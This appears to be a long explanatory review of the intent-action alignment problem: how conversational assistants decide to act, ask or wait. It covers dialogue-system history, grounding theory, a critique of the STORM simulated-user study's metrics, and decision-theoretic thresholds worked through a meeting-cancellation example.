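# When a conversational assistant should act, ask or wait: the intent-action alignment problem

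## What it means to act, ask or wait in a conversation

Conversational assistants are programs that take requests in ordinary language, and many can now also operate a user's calendar, mailbox or files. With every message, the assistant has to decide whether it has enough information to act. Suppose a user with two meetings on Thursday types "Cancel my Thursday meeting." The wording is clear, but the assistant can only guess which meeting to cancel. Researchers call a request *underspecified* when it leaves out a detail on which the right action depends.

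The assistant can *act*, *ask* or *wait*. Acting means carrying out the request, either by giving a full answer or by changing something through a tool such as a calendar program. Asking means putting a clarifying question to the user before acting, such as whether they mean the budget review or the supplier call. Waiting means doing neither yet, because the user may add information unprompted. People often type a request in pieces, and the user may already be typing "the supplier one".

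*Premature action* is acting before the available information, or the user's permission, justifies it. If the assistant picks the budget review and deletes it, the other attendees receive a cancellation notice, and restoring the entry does not retract the notice. *Over-asking* is asking when the answer would not change the action enough to justify the user's effort. "Which meeting do you mean?" is a needless question if the calendar holds only one. Even when information is missing, a question can be too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a set of test tasks for coding agents, counts as a failure any generic query such as "Can you provide more details?", because the user has to guess what the system lacks. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent told to "clean up" some data silently assumes that this means deleting every incomplete row. Waiting can also be a mistake, since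 it only delays the result if the user has finished and expects one.

A user's *intent* is what the user wants done, including details they have not stated or not yet decided. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models intent as a hidden state that the system can only infer from the messages so far. With each new message, the user may reveal a new detail ("the supplier call"), revise an old one ("sorry, I meant Friday") or switch to a different task ("actually, just move it"). In *When to Act, When to Wait*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2025) named the resulting difficulty the Intent-Action Alignment Problem. The system has to tell whether a request that makes sense to it is also "truly ready for a system to act upon". They study this problem with their framework, STORM, which uses a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user in an experiment.

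### Finished, understood, ready

Qian and colleagues' definition separates understanding from readiness. A further condition comes before both, namely that the user has finished speaking.

In text chat the user marks the end of a message by pressing "send". *FireRedChat* (2025), which describes a voice system, points out that such systems get no equivalent signal and have to detect the end of the turn themselves. It treats the turn as over when the user has completed the intended message, regardless of what the microphone picks up. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) describes a broader shift from timing silences to weighing what the user said. *Less can be More* (Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea by training the same small classifier on different combinations of raw sound, intonation and text. Sound plus intonation gave the best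 balance of accuracy and speed, with an F1 score (a joint measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93, false alarms at 7.8% and a median delay of 400 milliseconds. Adding text made the classifier cut in early more often and did not improve its accuracy. So a system can apparently detect that someone has stopped talking with very little grasp of what they said, but this doesn't show whether the request is complete. Pressing "send" doesn't show that either, because the user may be partway through writing another message.

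Linguists often describe understanding using a ladder of four levels from the psychologist Herbert Clark. The hearer attends to the speaker, identifies the words, recognises what the speaker means, and finally takes up what the speaker proposes, which Clark calls *uptake*. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) points out that nobody can complete a level without completing all the lower ones, and that success at a higher level is evidence of success below. If Anna asks Barny to sit and he sits on the right chair, she can infer that he heard her and knew which chair she meant. Speakers rely on such evidence for *grounding*, which means establishing that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. An assistant's actions can be poorer evidence than Barny's. A cancelled meeting shows that the assistant recognised a request to cancel something, but the user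 may not notice for days that it cancelled the wrong thing.

Readiness matters between the top two levels, after a person has understood an utterance and before they go along with it. Schlöder and Fernández, in *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, collected questions that people ask at this point. In one recorded session, a person guiding another through the construction of a paper aeroplane told him to put some parts "in between there", and the follower replied, "in between how?" He seemed quite willing and understood the words, but he could not carry out the step. Schlöder and Fernández trace such questions to preconditions for any joint task: the speaker has sufficient reason to take part, the hearer has no reason to refuse, and both have the knowledge and ability the task requires. Questions about instructions arise mostly at this level, according to *Taking Action Towards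 Graceful Interaction* (2024).

The Thursday request is harder to place on the ladder. The same paper puts problems of reference, such as which meeting "my Thursday meeting" refers to, one level down, with recognition. On that reading, the assistant has not fully understood the user, even if it could paraphrase the sentence correctly. If there were only one Thursday meeting, the reference problem would disappear, but "cancel" could still mean either calling the meeting off for everyone or only withdrawing from it. Readiness is a separate condition in both cases. Human practice does not supply an easy rule for such cases either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask directly about an ambiguous phrase, although leaving it unresolved can force a clarification later in the conversation. It also found that language models sometimes did ask.

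### How earlier systems decided

For more than thirty years, the industry's dominant design for task-oriented systems fixed in advance when the system would ask and when it would act. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this design to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. The designer gives each task a *frame*, a list of fields called *slots*, and writes a question for filling each slot. A flight booking needs an origin, a destination, a date and a time, and the question for the date might be "What day would you like to leave?" The program extracts whatever values it can from the user's sentence, asks about the empty slots until none remain, then queries a database and reports back. Apple's Siri brought the design to phones around 2010.

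Removing a calendar appointment is one of the textbook's examples of a task that such a system might recognise. The designer decides in advance which details the program needs before it acts, and gives the task a slot for each one. If the task has slots for a day and a time, the program will respond to "Cancel my Thursday meeting" by asking for the time, even when the user has only one meeting that day. If the only slot is for the day, the program will go ahead without asking, even when the user has two meetings that day.

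These systems also checked their understanding before they executed anything. With explicit confirmation, the program repeats the request and adds "Is that correct?" With implicit confirmation, it includes what it understood in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"), so that the user can object. Explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct but is slow and awkward, so designers often based the choice on a confidence score with three thresholds. The program rejects an utterance as not understood if it scores below the first threshold, confirms explicitly between the first and second, confirms implicitly between the second and third, and doesn't confirm above the third. But the score usually comes from the speech recogniser and measures only whether the program recognised the words correctly. If it transcribed the Thursday request perfectly, it would act without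 confirming.

*Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (Traum and Allen, 1994) proposes a more general rule, that conversation creates obligations distinct from anyone's goals. A question obliges the hearer to answer or to admit that they cannot. A request obliges the hearer to accept or reject it, and an utterance the hearer has not understood creates an obligation to repair it. People can break these rules, but others may then hold them to account. The paper uses these obligations to explain why people answer questions at all. The usual theory was that the hearer recognises the speaker's goal and adopts it, but people generally tell a stranger the time even when they have no stake in the stranger's plans, and politicians at press conferences respond to questions they would rather not answer.

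They built the idea into TRAINS, a planning assistant for moving freight by rail. Its dialogue component considers what to do next in a fixed order of priority:

1. Meet any discourse obligations, such as answering a question or addressing a request.
2. Do not interrupt the user's turn.
3. Say whatever it already intends to say.
4. Ground what has gone before, by acknowledging or repairing it.
5. Negotiate the plan, by accepting, rejecting or making proposals.
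6. Pursue its own high-level goals, which include completing the plan and executing it.

In this scheme, asking falls under the first item. The system accepts a reasonable request, rejects an unreasonable one, and will "attempt to clarify the parameters" when it lacks the information to decide. Waiting follows from the second item. In a sample dialogue about shipping oranges, the user makes two statements in a row, and the system interprets both without replying because the user still has the turn, though it will step in after a long pause. Acting comes last, when the system executes a complete plan that both sides share. Given the Thursday request, such a system would incur an obligation to respond, find that it could not choose between the meetings, and form the intention to ask, normally holding the question until the user gave up the turn.

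The rule does not define sufficient information. This omission mattered little in a small world of engines, boxcars and oranges, because a separate planning program could check whether a plan was executable. It does cause a problem in one of Traum and Allen's own examples, where several engines would serve equally well. They suggest that the system could consult a preference based on past experience, offer the user a choice, or pick an engine arbitrarily and propose it, but they do not specify which it should do.

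### Why language models reopened the question

Systems built on large language models don't need a fixed list of fields to fill in. *Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contrasts classical designs, which attached a discrete set of actions to each goal, with systems that compose their replies freely and call other software as they go. A language model has no empty slot to make it stop, as a frame-based program does, and it can produce a plausible answer to almost any input.

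Conversational assistants have tended to answer by default rather than ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation and earlier on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Those models are old now, but newer systems still tend to answer without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details from research questions and gave the shortened versions to three research agents, one of them running on GPT-5.4. The resulting reports met the original need less well. For the two agents whose citations could be checked, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. A reader would therefore see a properly sourced report,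 with little to suggest that it answered a somewhat different question.

Wen and colleagues also argue that systems should distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can provide. The Thursday request involves both. The assistant can open the calendar, which changes nothing, and find that there are two meetings, but only the user can say which one to drop.

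Wrong guesses can also do more harm now that many of these systems are *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools. A wrong guess early in an agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of steps it takes on one task, can affect every later step, and those steps may include sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, promises help "before you ask", so there may be no request to interpret. In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has recently bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". The need for approval is a matter of *authorisation*, the scope of action the user has permitted,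 which is distinct from the outcome the user wants. Almost anyone would like the money back, but that doesn't mean they have told an agent to file a claim. Likewise, a user who asks the assistant to cancel one Thursday meeting has not permitted it to cancel both, even though doing so would be certain to remove the right one.

### Five views of how to decide

Researchers have proposed five broad ways of filling the gap that Traum and Allen left. The first is that the system should wait until the user's intent has formed and help it form through conversation, which Inan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, treat as joint action rather than as an interface. In the second, which *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents, the system estimates the *value of information*, meaning how much the expected result improves if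 it learns something before acting, and asks only when that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The third is to act immediately on an openly stated assumption and then correct any mistakes, much as the incremental systems that Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025) review in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* begin work on partial input and revise it. The fourth, used in *CLEAT* (2026), is to write no explicit rule and train models on how conversations turn out, so that they learn when to ask or, in some cases, whether the user is about to send another message. The fifth is to get permission before any consequential action, which fits the call in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) to keep the human as the final authority on intent.

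## Wait until the user's intent has formed

The user with two meetings on Thursday knows which one to cancel, so the assistant only has to find out. Other requests leave out details because the user hasn't decided them yet. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may know that Taylor is retiring but not have thought about how long the toast should be or whether it should be funny. The assistant can't learn these decisions by asking, because the user hasn't made them. If it writes the toast straight away, it makes those decisions for the user, who may never notice that there were any to make.

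The argument for waiting is based on requests of this kind. Before giving a result, the assistant can ask questions and suggest options, or stay quiet while the user thinks.

### From a goal to an intention

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) uses the toast to explain why people find it hard to tell a language model what they want. It builds on the design theorist Donald Norman's model, which divides the use of any device into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions, carries it out, perceives what happened, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Interface researchers have mostly taken the forming of intentions for granted. If someone clicks the "Bold" button, a designer has little reason to wonder how they came to want bold text. A language model works out the actions and carries them out, so the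 user's main remaining task before the output arrives is to form the intention.

They call the resulting difficulty the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between what a person first has in mind and a prompt that anticipates what the model could do with it. They divide it into three gaps. In the *capability gap*, the user cannot turn the goal into a procedure. For instance, a request to cut a two-page text to one page doesn't settle which points matter most or which nuances can go. In the *instruction gap*, the user has an intention but can't find the wording that gets the model to follow it. In the *intentionality gap*, the user has to judge the output without having worked out what it should have been about.

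Timing matters most for the intentionality gap. When people write a toast themselves, they plan, draft and review repeatedly, and they discover what they want to say partly by trying to say it. If they delegate the toast to a model, they go straight from the goal to reviewing the model's draft. They have no attempt of their own to compare that draft with, so they would struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how.

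### What a first draft does to the user

Subramonyam and colleagues think that letting the user ask for changes is less of a safeguard than it looks, because the first draft can change what the user wants. They cite research in which people grew attached to an early solution, whether or not it was their own, and polished it instead of looking for alternatives. They suggest that people with less developed intentions may fixate more strongly, since they know less about what a good result would look like. For example, if the assistant writes a jokey toast, the user may swap two of the jokes and never think of the sincere speech they would have preferred. Nothing in the conversation would look like an error, and the user might well say they were pleased.

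This is the strongest argument for waiting, because it applies even when corrections take no effort. But the evidence for it is indirect. The research on fixation concerns human problem solving and design. Subramonyam and colleagues analysed three interfaces in detail and reviewed 12 systems for design patterns, but ran no experiment with users. They also cite an early study of artists who were asked to draw a still life. The artists who handled and rearranged the objects before drawing produced work that experts judged more original and of higher quality, and they had more professional recognition years later. But the artists chose how much to explore, so the more able or more committed ones may have explored more.

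Subramonyam and colleagues also accept that envisioning takes effort and isn't always worth it. If the user only needs a satisfactory answer, it may be sensible to state the goal and take what comes back. One can accept that the gulf exists and still disagree about when the assistant should act, and their recommendations don't all involve delay. One is a specialised tool that detects what a prompt lacks and asks for it ("who is your audience?"), which fits the waiting view. Another is to produce several outputs at once, so that the user can see which comes closest. A user who sees a jokey toast beside a sincere one has less reason to fixate on either, and the assistant hasn't waited. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better.

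### Agreeing on the plan through conversation

Grounding theory gives a different reason to talk before acting. Inan and colleagues give the example of two agents arranging a meeting. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other replies "Confirmed", but both wrongly assume they share a time zone. Each message is clear and each agent does what it said it would, but neither has checked the time zone.

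Their account of what went wrong draws on Clark's work with Susan Brennan and on Traum's computational theory of grounding. In this tradition, information joins the *common ground*, the set of things both parties can take as agreed, after one of them presents it and the other gives enough evidence of having taken it up. A private inference doesn't qualify, however accurate it is. Traum specified how acknowledgements and repairs change this shared record during a conversation. Suppose an assistant reads the user's mail and concludes that "my Thursday meeting" is the supplier call. This belief about the user's intent becomes common ground only after the assistant mentions the supplier call and the user accepts.

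Inan and colleagues argue that most current agents skip this step. An agent reasons internally, settles on a plan and then uses language to report it. They want agents to keep agreed commitments separate from private guesses, and to treat a clarifying question as one of the actions a plan can contain. When an agent books the wrong flight, researchers usually evaluate whether it used its tools correctly. Inan and colleagues would evaluate whether it verified its interpretation before booking.

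The theory supports waiting, but not until every detail is settled. Inan and colleagues hold that nobody can fully resolve the ambiguity of a goal before action begins, and that people don't try to. They cite Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, which says that speakers leave things unsaid when they share enough background and can easily repair a misunderstanding. Someone who asks a mutual friend for "a toast for Taylor" is being efficient, and it would be tiresome if the friend insisted on a full specification. How much understanding is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake, so cancelling the supplier call needs more agreement than writing a rough draft does.

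Inan and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, and it includes no experiments. They cite earlier findings, including that ambiguous goals made agents worse at writing chart code unless they resolved the ambiguity with the user, and that deliberate slowdowns have reduced errors in several kinds of system. These findings support checking an unclear request, but they don't show how often the user's intent was still unformed when the request arrived, which is the claim that distinguishes the waiting view.

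### How STORM simulates an unformed intent

Researchers cannot watch a person's intent become clearer, and people can rarely report their thoughts from moment to moment. Qian and colleagues dealt with this by having STORM's simulated user write its thoughts down. The framework works as follows:

1. A program builds a user profile by drawing attributes such as age group, technical experience and patience at random from fixed lists. GPT-4o-mini adds a name, a short description and preferences for one of 15 tasks, which range from resetting a password to renting an apartment or booking a nurse for the user's father.
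2. The program masks 0, 40, 60 or 80% of the profile's attributes, marking them as unknown. The higher levels stand for a user with only a vague notion of the goal.
3. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn it writes private "inner thoughts", a private satisfaction score between 0 and 1 with a reason for it, and then a visible message of 20 to 100 characters.
4. Another model plays the assistant and replies in 30 to 150 characters. It sees the visible messages but never the inner thoughts or the satisfaction scores. In one condition it also receives the profile, and in the other it doesn't.
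5. GPT-4o, acting as judge, reads each pair of consecutive turns together with the inner thoughts. It decides whether the user's clarity improved, stayed the same or decreased.

Qian and colleagues tested four assistants, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and Llama 3.3 70B. They tested each assistant on 600 profiles under two conditions, which produced 4,800 dialogues, or 150 for each combination of assistant, masking level and condition.

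In one of the paper's examples from the nurse task, an assistant without the profile asked which city the user was in. The simulated user found this repetitive, since it had already mentioned the location, and its satisfaction fell by 0.2. In another, an assistant with the profile asked whether the user had preferred nursing agencies. Satisfaction rose by 0.1, and the simulated user noted privately that it needed to remember which ones it liked. The question about agencies got the simulated user to think about its own preferences, whereas the one about the city only retrieved a fact. The case for waiting depends on assistants asking questions that prompt this kind of thinking, but six selected examples, with changes of 0.2 at most, cannot show how often they do.

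It is also unclear how well a role-playing model can simulate a person making up their mind. The difficulty setting controls how vague and disorderly the simulated user is, and at higher settings the instructions call for phrases like "something modern" and for contradictory requirements. If the assistant asks about a masked attribute, GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, has to invent an answer or stay vague. People sometimes do the same, but they also remember last year's party or picture Taylor's face. Qian and colleagues cite Subramonyam and colleagues as empirical evidence that the attributes in their user profiles affect how people form intentions, but the cited paper is theoretical and can't provide that evidence.

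### How STORM measures progress

*Intent evolution* is the change in the user's clarity from one turn to the next:

intent evolution at turn t = clarity at turn t − clarity at turn t−1

A positive value means the user has a clearer idea of what they want than they did a turn earlier. The simulated user never gives its clarity as a number, so the value has to come from an analysis of its inner thoughts.

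The *Clarify* score is meant to measure how well the assistant brings about such improvements, but Qian and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the framework, they define a clarity score for each reply as a weighted sum of the change in clarity, the change in satisfaction and the progress towards the goal, without giving the weights. In the experiment, Clarify is the judge's turn-by-turn assessment of whether the reply made the user's intent clearer. The judge can answer only "Improve", "Not Change" or "Decrease", but the published scores run from 4.66 to 7.75, and they don't explain how they convert the answers into scores. If Clarify counts the turns that brought an improvement, longer conversations would tend to score higher regardless of their quality.

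The third measure, *Satisfaction-Seeking Actions* or SSA, combines average satisfaction with Clarify. The paper prints two formulas for it. In the main text, the scaling factor of 7.75 multiplies both parts:

SSA = 7.75 × (0.7 × satisfaction + 0.3 × Clarify)

In the appendix, it multiplies only satisfaction, which brings a score between 0 and 1 up to the scale of the Clarify scores:

SSA = 0.7 × (7.75 × satisfaction) + 0.3 × Clarify

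The published results use the appendix version of the formula. With nothing masked and no profile, Claude has a satisfaction of 0.83 and a Clarify score of 5.23, so the formula gives 0.7 × 7.75 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 5.23 = 6.07, as published. The main-text version would give 16.66. The appendix formula also reproduces every other row, allowing for rounding, except Claude at 80% masking, where it gives 5.75 and the published figure is 6.36. Substituting 0.91, Claude's satisfaction *with* a profile, gives 6.35, so the published figure may have been calculated with a number from the wrong column.

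A combined score also hides differences that matter here. With nothing masked, Llama scores 6.07 as well, but with much lower satisfaction (0.70) and a much higher Clarify score (7.58).

### Does missing information help?

Qian and colleagues' main finding is that moderate uncertainty, with 40 to 60% of the user's profile unknown, can produce better results than complete information. They suggest that a full profile makes the assistant more likely to presume. They report that assistants with the full profiles of older users sometimes assumed from age alone that the user needed simplified instructions. When part of the profile was hidden, the assistants assessed the individual and often found the user more capable than that assumption implied. If the finding held up, it would support waiting, because it would mean that an assistant can do better by exploring than by acting on everything it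 has on file.

The table below gives the average satisfaction and then the Clarify score for the conversations in which the assistant had no profile.

| Assistant | 0% masked | 40% masked | 60% masked | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 / 5.23 | 0.78 / 4.80 | 0.92 / 4.66 | 0.80 / 4.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 / 5.97 | 0.75 / 5.84 | 0.77 / 5.69 | 0.80 / 5.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.74 / 6.83 | 0.74 / 6.55 | 0.75 / 6.50 | 0.79 / 6.45 |
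| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.70 / 7.58 | 0.67 / 7.59 | 0.71 / 7.58 | 0.76 / 7.75 |

The case for a moderate optimum rests largely on one score, Claude's 0.92 for satisfaction at 60%. The other three assistants score highest at 80%, where the simulated user has the fewest settled preferences. This may be because a user who wants little in particular is easier to please.

Claude's 0.92 is odd because every other score without a profile lies between 0.67 and 0.83, while scores with a profile lie between 0.85 and 0.92. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the share of highly satisfied users rose from 62.7% at 40% masking to 86.7% at 60%, then fell to 65.3% at 80%, with 150 conversations at each level. The next row appears to have a column error, so some conversations may have ended up in the wrong condition. Nothing in the paper confirms that, but a rerun would settle the question.

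Even if the 0.92 is right, it can't support Qian and colleagues' explanation. Without a profile, the assistant sees none of the user's attributes at any masking level, so the only difference for Claude between 0% and 60% masking was a vaguer simulated user. Comparing the conditions with and without a profile doesn't isolate the effect of information either, because assistants without a profile were told not to make assumptions about the user, while assistants with one were told to take it into account.

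The conversations with a profile are a closer test of the claim, and masking made little difference in them. Claude's satisfaction score was 0.91 with nothing masked, then 0.92, 0.88 and 0.91 as masking increased. Gemini's score rose the most, from 0.89 to 0.91 at 60% masking, while Llama's declined to 0.85 at 80%. Qian and colleagues published no Clarify scores for this condition, so it remains unknown whether a partial profile leaves users clearer about their own needs. A cleaner experiment would give the simulated user a complete set of preferences and hide different amounts of it from the assistant alone.

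The profile itself did seem to help. Satisfaction was higher with it in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.23, and the only exception was Claude at 60%. This is roughly what one would expect if knowing more about the user is useful, and it doesn't fit well with advice to withhold information.

Qian and colleagues also report that Claude's replies at 60% masking produced 18% more improvement in users' inner clarity than at 0%. Yet Claude's Clarify score, which is meant to measure that improvement, fell by about 11% over the same range, from 5.23 to 4.66. The two figures may measure different things, but the paper doesn't define the 18%. GPT-4o-mini's and Gemini's Clarify scores also fell as masking increased. Only Llama's held steady, with a slight rise at 80%.

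They also recommend different levels of uncertainty for different tasks: around 40% for simple technical help, 60% for medical appointments and 60 to 80% for housing. These percentages are hard to justify because the results table doesn't separate the tasks, and an even split would leave only about 30 conversations for each category in each cell. It is still reasonable to expect someone choosing an accessible home to need longer to decide than someone resetting a password.

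### Language models on every side

Language models played both the user and the assistant, and produced all the scores. Qian and colleagues defend this setup in three ways. They say the scoring is transparent, since every score comes with a written reason that anyone can inspect. They also point out that the inner thoughts, the reasons and the visible messages are consistent with one another, which they take as strong evidence that the scores are more than random noise. Finally, they argue that the simulated user did not favour assistants running on the same model, because GPT-4o-mini did not rank first when it played both roles.

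The point about favouritism holds up reasonably well, since GPT-4o-mini has the lowest SSA score of all, 5.87, when averaged over the four masking levels. The other two defences are weaker. GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts, the score and the message in a single reply, so we would expect them to agree. A written reason shows how the model accounted for a score, but even a clear reason may bear no relation to how a real person would have felt. If the program finds no valid satisfaction score in a message, it records 0.5, which makes the averages a little less transparent than they look.

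STORM lacks a comparison with real users. Researchers could ask people to describe what they want before and after a conversation, then check whether the judge's verdicts match how those descriptions change. Until someone does that, STORM's results describe how these particular models behave with one another and leave open whether simulated users resemble real ones.

### Satisfied, but no clearer

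At every masking level, the assistants rank in opposite orders on satisfaction and Clarify score, except that Claude and GPT-4o-mini tie on satisfaction at 80%. This pattern does not depend on the odd Claude cell. Claude's simulated users were the most satisfied but gained the least clarity, and the opposite was true of Llama's. Qian and colleagues also describe users whose inner thoughts still showed confusion after they had expressed satisfaction. This uncertainty lasted longer in medical and housing tasks, even when the conversation seemed to be going smoothly.

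Four assistants are a small sample, and differences in conversation length might explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern fits Subramonyam and colleagues' worry about first drafts, because the person who settles for the jokey toast is also satisfied without having worked out what they wanted. If real users behave the same way, an assistant cannot take a satisfied reply as a sign that the user's intent has formed. Systems trained to maximise satisfaction could learn to skip the questions that help people think, and Qian and colleagues' summary score gives satisfaction a weight of 70%.

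They take this as a reason to build "patience-aware" systems, which would distinguish a user who needs time to think from one who wants an immediate answer. The aim is sensible, but STORM doesn't test whether any assistant can do this. Qian and colleagues set out to find when a user's goal is clear enough to act on, but none of the scores they report measures this. Even the score called Satisfaction-Seeking Actions doesn't count actions. The framework allows an assistant to reply by carrying out an action, but the assistants in the experiment could only write short messages, so none of them could book the nurse too early. The framework also defines an overall performance score that includes turn efficiency, which might penalise needless delay, but the published results don't include that overall score.

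A direct test would have to compare the turn at which the user's preferences first determine the right action with the turn at which the assistant acts. For the Thursday request, the first of these is the turn at which the user mentions the supplier call. For the toast there may be no such turn, because each answer can raise a new choice and the user could keep refining the idea until the party. An assistant that waits therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Inan and colleagues suggest that an agent should check with the user whenever its uncertainty about their intent exceeds a threshold, but they don't say where to set the threshold.

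## Calculate whether a question is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a way to set that threshold. The assistant estimates how good the result of each possible action would be for each thing the user might mean, and weights those estimates by how likely each meaning is. It then picks the action with the highest average. Asking a question is one of the actions, and its score is lowered to account for the user's effort.

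### Thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to office software. Its twelve principles include weighing the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty, timing help to suit the user's attention, and "doing less" but doing it correctly when unsure. Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails.

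When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not identify the day, it displayed the whole week.

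To find the cut-offs, Horvitz gives a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, then:

value of acting = p × (value of acting if they want it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if they don't)

The value of doing nothing has the same form. As p rises, acting gains on doing nothing, and the two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives:

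p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here the harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want help, and the benefit is how much better acting is when they do. The threshold depends on the situation. A calendar that pops up annoys someone more if they are concentrating on other work, which increases the harm and raises the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more if the help doesn't come, which increases the benefit and lowers the threshold.

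The option to ask a question adds a third line to the graph and a second threshold. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking first is worth 0.8 either way because the question is a small nuisance. If p is the probability that acting is right, then acting is worth p on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

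LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz and his colleagues measured how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, which LookOut used to set the delay. It could also fit a curve to an individual user from their behavior. The delay gave users time to finish reading, so it addressed attention rather than missing information. Horvitz describes the design in detail but reports no experiment on whether the thresholds or delays helped users.

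### Dialogue as a partially observable decision process

LookOut made one decision about one possible goal. In a conversation, a user may have many possible goals, and each reply affects what the system should do next. In 2007 Jason Williams and Steve Young modelled spoken dialogue as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a general way to describe a series of decisions by a system that can't see the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In spoken dialogue, the system can't observe the user's intent, and speech adds further uncertainty. Williams explains in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (2010) that recognition errors are widespread and no system can detect them reliably, so a system can never be certain of the state of the conversation.

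Three parts of the model matter here:

- The *belief state* is a probability for each possible state, such as 70% that "my Thursday meeting" means the budget review and 30% that it means the supplier call.
- The *reward* is a number for each action in each state. It is high for cancelling the right meeting, very low for cancelling the wrong one, and slightly negative for asking a question.
- The *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief state. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over the whole conversation.

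After each reply, the system updates its belief state using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each intent by the chance that a user with that intent would have produced the reply, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the system asks which meeting to cancel, and its speech recogniser, which is right 90% of the time, returns "the supplier call". The supplier call gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the budget review gets 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability of the supplier call is therefore 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 79%. A frame-based program would probably have filled the slot and gone ahead, but a POMDP system still gives the budget review a 21% probability and may check again.

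The policy is hard to compute because it has to cover every possible combination of probabilities and every conversation that might follow. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe the exact computation as intractable. Williams reports that small "toy" systems confirmed the benefits of the approach, but that applying it straightforwardly ran into problems. Practical systems therefore have to approximate, and today they usually do so by considering only one question at a time.

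### The Thursday meeting in numbers

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user means the budget review. Cancelling the right meeting is worth 10 and cancelling the wrong one is worth −20. Being asked a question is worth −2 to the user, who gives a true answer.

Acting now: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Asking first: 10 − 2 = 8

The assistant can expect 10 from acting with the answer and 1 from its best action without it. The value of information is the difference, 9, so the question would be worth asking at any cost below 9. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the concept to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and notes that Rao and Daumé used a version of it to rank clarifying questions in 2018.

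Before subtracting the cost of asking, the value of information in this sense can be zero but not negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. For example, if the assistant asked why the user wanted to cancel, it might learn a lot about the user but nothing about which meeting to remove. Methods that choose the question with the greatest *information gain*, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, can go wrong here because they count any reduction, even one that doesn't help the assistant choose an action.

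To find how confident the assistant must be before it acts, replace 70% with p. A mistake turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 20, a difference of 30, so acting is worth 10 − 30 × (1 − p). Asking is worth 10 − 2. Acting is at least as good when 30 × (1 − p) is no more than 2, and therefore:

confidence needed = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake) = 1 − 2/30, or about 93%

If the user can repair a wrong cancellation, and the repair lowers the value of the outcome by 5, a mistake still ends at 10 − 5 = 5. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, compared with 8 for asking. The confidence needed to act falls to 1 − 2/5, or 60%, so the assistant should now act, even though its confidence is still 70%. A fixed rule such as "ask below 80% confidence" would get one of these two cases wrong.

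The same method covers waiting. Suppose again that the mistake is irreversible, but there is an 80% chance that the user will add the missing detail unprompted after a delay that costs 0.5. If they don't, the assistant asks.

Waiting: 0.8 × (10 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (10 − 0.5 − 2) = 9.1

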